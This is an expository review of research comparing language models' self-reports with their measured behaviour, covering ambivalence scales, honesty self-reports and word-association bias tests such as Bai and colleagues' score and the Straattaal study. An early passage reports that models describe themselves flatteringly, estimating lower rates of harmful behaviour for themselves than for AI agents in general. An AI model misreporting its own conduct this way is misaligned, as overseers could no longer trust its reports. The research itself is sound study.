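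On some of the evaluations, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, so self-knowledge could have helped a model predict its own behaviour. Three much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not describe themselves detectably more accurately than smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. When given only a description, models estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

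Kocielnik's team did not ask the models about other AI systems. The three models whose self-reports of honesty were strongly linked to their behaviour might therefore be describing how a good assistant handles confidence, and happen to behave that way themselves.

### Asking about ambivalence

A question meant to predict a model's advice would include both the object and the action, as in "How conflicted are you about recommending a zoo to a family planning a day out?" rather than "How conflicted are you about zoos?" On the split scales, the model would rate how good that recommendation would be, ignoring any drawbacks, and how bad it would be, ignoring any benefits. To measure behaviour, the researcher would ask the model for ideas for a family outing and record whether it suggests a zoo and how strongly.

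The felt question and the split scales need to be equally specific. If the split scales were about zoos in general and the felt question was about recommending one, the scores could disagree because they concern different things. Contreras found that even questions written for language models hardly predicted the models' behaviour, so comparing answers to general and specific versions would be worthwhile.

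The sycophancy results are the strongest reason to keep the question about felt ambivalence, each split scale and the request for advice in separate sessions, because earlier questions can affect both the model's later ratings and its advice.

A shared conversation is still useful as a comparison. If felt and potential ambivalence correlated at .7 in one conversation and .3 in separate ones, the difference would estimate how much the earlier text adds to the correlation. The researcher could then edit the conversation to find which part matters. Suppose a model rates the recommendation 8 for its good side and 1 for its bad side. The researcher changes the 1 to an 8 and asks how conflicted the model is. If it now reports much more conflict, its answer depends on the visible numbers. If the answer stays the same but differs from the one in a fresh conversation, the earlier questions, rather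 than the ratings, are probably responsible.

Besides asking how torn a typical person would be, the researcher could ask the same about AI assistants in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did. If those answers matched the model's split ratings as closely as its answers about itself did, agreement between its self-reports and its ratings in separate sessions wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge.

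## Self-reports compared with word-association tests

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, sorting words between social groups was the only task that produced a clearly negative link between models' intentions and their behavior. The task is based on an indirect test that psychologists designed to measure attitudes people can't or won't report. Several research groups have compared models' associations with their self-reports, and some found a wide gap while others found fairly close agreement.

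### The human test and its timings

The Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words using two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words. If somebody sorts "tulip" faster in the first round, the researcher infers that they associate flowers with pleasantness. The score is the difference between the person's average times in the two rounds, relative to how much their times vary.

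People who say they hold egalitarian views often show stereotyped associations on this test, and psychologists disagree about what that means. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes the older view, that the test reveals personal attitudes people hide or don't know they have. On a newer view, the mind automatically records which things tend to occur together. Somebody who keeps reading about a group in crime stories may then associate the group with crime without believing the association is fair. The newer view fits language models well, since they also learn from which words occur together.

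### A version for models

A text model has no reaction times of the human kind. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore recorded which words a model pairs, not how fast it pairs them. Their test gives the model two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of words, and tells it to write one label after each word. The score is:

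bias = share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype + share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype − 1

In one reply, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven school subjects, five of them arts or humanities, and "boy" with seven others, five of them sciences or mathematics. The reply's score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or .43. A score of 1 means complete stereotyping, 0 means an even split and −1 means a complete reversal.

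Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of them. In one list, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black". Yet GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on standard benchmarks. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to say which person was at fault, it said so 98 per cent of the time.

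Stronger associations were also linked to more biased decisions. In one scenario, GPT-4 had to suggest which spouse, Julia or Ben, should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across all the scenarios, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, Bai and colleagues calculated this link by putting the word test and the decision in the same prompt, so the model could see its own pairings when it decided. Priming may explain some of the link, as it did for sycophancy when models rated themselves first.

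Bai and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with human ones. In a preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), they called the score "LLM Implicit Bias", but the published version uses "word association bias". The second name is safer because the procedure does not show that a pairing is automatic.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, offer a closer equivalent to reaction time. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted the tokens in those steps. Four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, used more tokens when a task went against a common association than when it followed one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a reversed or inconsistent pattern, probably because its safety training led it to treat some of the associations as sensitive. A token count can therefore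 reflect a model's caution about a request as well as the strength of an association.

### Stereotyped pairings and rejected stereotypes

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an association test and a direct question about the same six stereotypes. In the association test, a model filled the blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to office as ___ relates to home" from a shuffled list of men's and women's names. For the direct question, the researchers filled the blanks with the groups themselves, in the stereotyped order, and asked how much the model agreed. They call this self-reflection, although the model judged a stereotype they supplied rather than its own earlier answers.

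Each model completed 200 trials of each test for each stereotype. On average, the models made the stereotyped pairing in 68 per cent of the association trials but agreed with the stereotyped sentence in 10 per cent of the direct trials. For age, GPT-4o made the stereotyped pairing 72 per cent of the time and never agreed with the sentence.

The two percentages have different baselines, which exaggerates the gap. A model with no bias could reject every stereotyped sentence and score 0 on the direct question. But in the association test, it would produce the stereotyped pairing a little over a quarter of the time if it picked two names at random, and half the time if it always picked one name from each group. The average for race was only 36 per cent, so those trials aren't evidence of racial bias. The average for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations was 92 per cent, which chance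 can't explain.

### Altruism in words, ratings and choices

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, added a measure of behavior. He had 24 models sort 32 words into "self-interest" and "other-interest", rate 15 statements about their own altruism, and choose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations. He first offered a balanced option too, but every model chose it every time, an extreme case of the midpoint problem.

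The average association score was .87 out of 1. Self-ratings averaged 77.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models chose the generous option 65.6 per cent of the time. Andric concludes from the last two figures that models overestimate their altruism by about 12 percentage points.

That conclusion treats a rating and a share of choices as if they had the same unit. An average rating of 5.65 out of 7 doesn't predict any particular share of generous choices, because that share depends on the situations, and some of these were harsh. In one, a friend with $100 could either keep it all or donate it all. In another, a stranger was drowning, and the choice was between swimming out and waiting for help. The models were also advising somebody else, and a generous adviser might well tell a friend to wait.

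A more basic problem with the association score is that a model only needs to know English to put "selfish" under self-interest. The positive words included "altruistic", "selfless" and "sharing", and the negative ones included "selfish" and "self-serving". Andric acknowledges that the test measures explicit associations of meaning, not unconscious attitudes. Ten of the 24 models scored above .9, which left little variation for any other measure to correlate with.

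Across 24 models, association scores correlated with self-ratings at .34 and with choices at .22, and self-ratings correlated with choices at .36. None of these correlations differs reliably from zero, but 24 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. In Andric's pilot with eight models, association scores and choices correlated at −.63, which shows how much correlations can vary in small samples.

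### Agreement about a Dutch street language

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) found that direct and indirect measures agreed more closely in models than in people. Straattaal, or "street language", is a variety of Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English, such as "doekoe" for money. Dutch people often associate it with migrants and their children.

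Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, such as Ayoub and Dennis. Separately, they rated how strongly they associated each variety with a migration background, from 0 to 100. The models took both tests under three conditions: with no instruction about perspective, when told to answer as a Straattaal user, and when told to answer as a non-user. This gave 21 pairs of scores, one for each model in each condition.

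These pairs had a rank correlation of .58. It rose to .67 when the word test also named the two varieties and indicated which name suggested a migration background. (A later passage in the paper gives .73 instead of .67.) Among 83 people who took the reaction-time test and gave the same kind of rating, the correlation was only .19.

The perspective instructions could have created some of the agreement, because answering as a Straattaal user lowered both scores. But they don't explain all of it, since the seven models' published averages, which pool the three perspectives, have a rank correlation of about .8 between the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 scored highest on both, and Qwen3-30B scored lowest on both. One plausible reason is that some models have learned more about Dutch society than others, and so make the expected link however the researcher asks.

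The correlation concerns a belief about who speaks Straattaal, not whether the models like or dislike it. The researchers also collected ratings from negative to positive, which depended heavily on the perspective the models were told to take. When told to answer as Straattaal users, all seven models rated it more favourably than standard Dutch. Comparing those ratings with results from a test that used pleasant and unpleasant words would be more relevant to attitudes, but the study didn't include such a test.

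Oldenhof and colleagues then gave 40 people a shorter version of the models' word test. In 100 of 160 completed tests, people assigned every Straattaal word to the name that suggested a migration background and every standard word to the other name. They had probably noticed the two categories and applied a rule. The researchers therefore describe the test as indirect but not implicit. People's scores on it didn't correlate significantly with their ratings either, but a correlation is hard to detect when most people give the same answers and scores vary little.

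### Average levels and rankings

The studies seem to conflict partly because they use "gap" for two different things. One is a difference in average level, such as Zhao and colleagues' 68 per cent versus 10 per cent. The other is a weak correlation, where the respondents or topics that score high on one measure don't reliably score high on the other.

| Comparison | Average levels | Correlation between associations and direct answers |
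|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, stereotypes | High for associations, low for direct answers | About .64 across 6 models; about .82 across 6 stereotypes |
| Andric, altruism | High for both | .34 across 24 models |
| Oldenhof and colleagues, models | Stereotyped on both for most models | .58 across 21 pairs of scores |
| Oldenhof and colleagues, people | Strongly stereotyped on both | .19 across 83 people |

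The correlations for Zhao and colleagues come from averaging their published scores. Each is very imprecise because it covers only six models or six stereotypes, but they are positive. The models rejected most stereotyped sentences, yet they agreed most often with those about occupations, where their pairings were also the most stereotyped. Both scores were lowest for race. In the Straattaal study, by contrast, nearly everybody made the expected link on both measures, but the people who made it most strongly on one didn't reliably do so on the other.

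If a model's reports of conflict were low on every topic but still rose and fell with its split ratings, the two measures would agree in the sense that matters for the comparison with people.

The correlations for models may also differ less than they appear. With 24 models, Andric's .34 is compatible with true values from about −.06 to .65. The .58 for Straattaal is compatible with values from roughly .2 to .8 if the 21 pairs of scores are treated as independent. They aren't independent, so the range would probably be wider.

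### What training and wording change

Developers train models not to endorse prejudice, which could lower direct scores without changing associations. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training two small Llama 3.2 models to prefer harmless replies over harmful ones. Agreement with stereotyped sentences fell almost to zero, while the rate of stereotyped pairings stayed roughly the same. Because the researchers changed only the training, this is the best evidence for a cause of the difference in level between the two measures.

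Such training isn't the only cause. Among Llama models that hadn't yet received it, the larger ones agreed with stereotypes less but paired words by stereotype more. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, agreed with 3 per cent of the sentences and made 72 per cent of the stereotyped pairings.

*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a comment on Bai and colleagues' preprint, suggests that training might affect one measure and not the other because fine-tuning changes a model's answers mainly for the kinds of prompt it covers. A request to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each word looks nothing like a request for an opinion about women. Consistent with this explanation, models in Bai and colleagues' experiments refused about 20 per cent of the decision tests but none of the word tests.

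A model may also fail to recognise that a word list concerns a social group. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined internal activations and found that models trained to be harmless were less likely than models without this training to represent race when the context was ambiguous. "Black" and "white" can be colours, and if a model reads them that way, nothing prompts it to apply what it learned about racism. Sun and colleagues found that this training increased biased associations, whereas Zhao and colleagues found them stable.

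Naming the group doesn't always reduce the bias, which suggests that failing to notice the group isn't the whole explanation. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) describes a word test that used "transgender" and "cisgender" as its labels. Models still mostly gave the negative words to "transgender", although they showed no bias when asked directly. In the Straattaal study, naming the groups made the pairings more stereotyped. It also made the word test more like the rating task, which named the groups too, and this may be why the correlation rose from .58 to .67.

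Letting a model reason first can shrink the gap. Apsel and Jones gave Bai and colleagues' test to models from four developers, with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1's average bias score fell from .59 to .18. OpenAI's score fell from .41 to .13, but that comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Reasoning made almost no difference to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B.

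The reduction was largest for stereotypes about race and guilt, and smallest for skin tone and weight, where words such as "dark" and "thin" have ordinary meanings that aren't about people. Reasoning didn't weaken associations unrelated to social groups. For example, "cause" is a neutral word that tends to appear beside bad things such as damage and illness. Apparently, reasoning doesn't suppress learned associations in general. It may help some models recognise a stereotype and avoid it, in which case the word test starts to measure the same trained caution as the direct question.

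An ambivalence test could have the same problem, because reasoning might lead a model to balance its split ratings on a sensitive topic or to moderate the conflict it reports. Researchers should use the same reasoning setting for both measures, and ideally run the test once with reasoning on and once with it off.

### A conflict between measures

Suppose a model rates the good side of older workers 8 and their bad side 0, and reports no conflict about them. In a word-association test, it then pairs nearly every unpleasant word with "old" and nearly every pleasant one with "young". Its felt ambivalence is 0 and its similarity-intensity index is −4, so it isn't ambivalent on either measure. But its favourable direct answers differ from its unfavourable associations, a mismatch that some psychologists call implicit-explicit ambivalence when it occurs in people.

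Zoppolat, Righetti and colleagues measured all three kinds of ambivalence toward romantic partners in *A Systematic Study of Ambivalence and Well-Being in Romantic Relationships* (2024). They ran four studies in the Netherlands with 1,134 people in total, though not every study included every measure. They measured felt ambivalence with questions such as "how conflicted do you feel about your partner?", according to Zoppolat's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They calculated potential ambivalence by putting separate positive and negative ratings into the similarity-intensity formula.

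The researchers measured implicit-explicit ambivalence as the discrepancy between how satisfied people said they were and how favourably they reacted in a speeded task, after putting both scores on a common scale. One version of the task used pictures of the person's partner together with positive and negative words.

The table shows how the measures can give different results for three invented people, who answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives the discrepancy in standard deviations.

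| Person | Good side | Bad side | Potential ambivalence | Felt ambivalence | Implicit-explicit discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bram | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Carla | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 | 0 |

Bram and Carla give the same ratings, but only Carla feels torn. Anna reports a happy relationship but reacts less favourably to her partner than most people do to theirs. This discrepancy doesn't prove that she has any negative reaction, because the common scale compares her with the other participants. If nearly everybody reacts very warmly, a mildly warm reaction counts as low.

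People with higher felt or potential ambivalence reported lower well-being, and felt ambivalence was more strongly linked than potential ambivalence to problems in the relationship. Implicit-explicit ambivalence was not reliably linked to either personal well-being or the state of the relationship. A conflict people don't notice may do them little harm, or the speeded tasks may have measured it badly. Zoppolat and colleagues consider the second explanation possible, since their implicit measures did not correlate consistently with the other measures.

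The term is harder to justify for a model. In people, the idea depends on a difference between automatic reactions and considered answers. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that a model uses the same parameters for self-reports and word-association tests, so conflicting results may only show that different prompts draw on different parts of what it has learned. "Conflict between measures" describes the result without assuming two kinds of attitude.

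The word test also can't replace the split scales, because it forces a choice between two groups. A model that links both young and old workers with pleasant words, but the young slightly more, could give every pleasant word to "young" and every unpleasant one to "old". It would score 1, the same as a model that links no pleasant words with old workers. The score only compares the two groups, so it doesn't show whether the associations with either are mixed.

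A test of one object at a time would come closer to measuring potential ambivalence. In two of their studies, Zoppolat and colleagues similarly measured positive and negative reactions to the partner separately and put them into the similarity-intensity formula. A researcher could give a model ten pleasant and ten unpleasant words and ask which go with zoos, allowing any number of each. Choosing seven pleasant and six unpleasant words would give an index of 5.5. The list would have to avoid words that are true of zoos by definition, or it would repeat the problem with "selfish" and self-interest. Even then, a model might choose "cruel" because people often write it about zoos, so the researcher would need to check whether the index predicts the model's own advice about visiting one.
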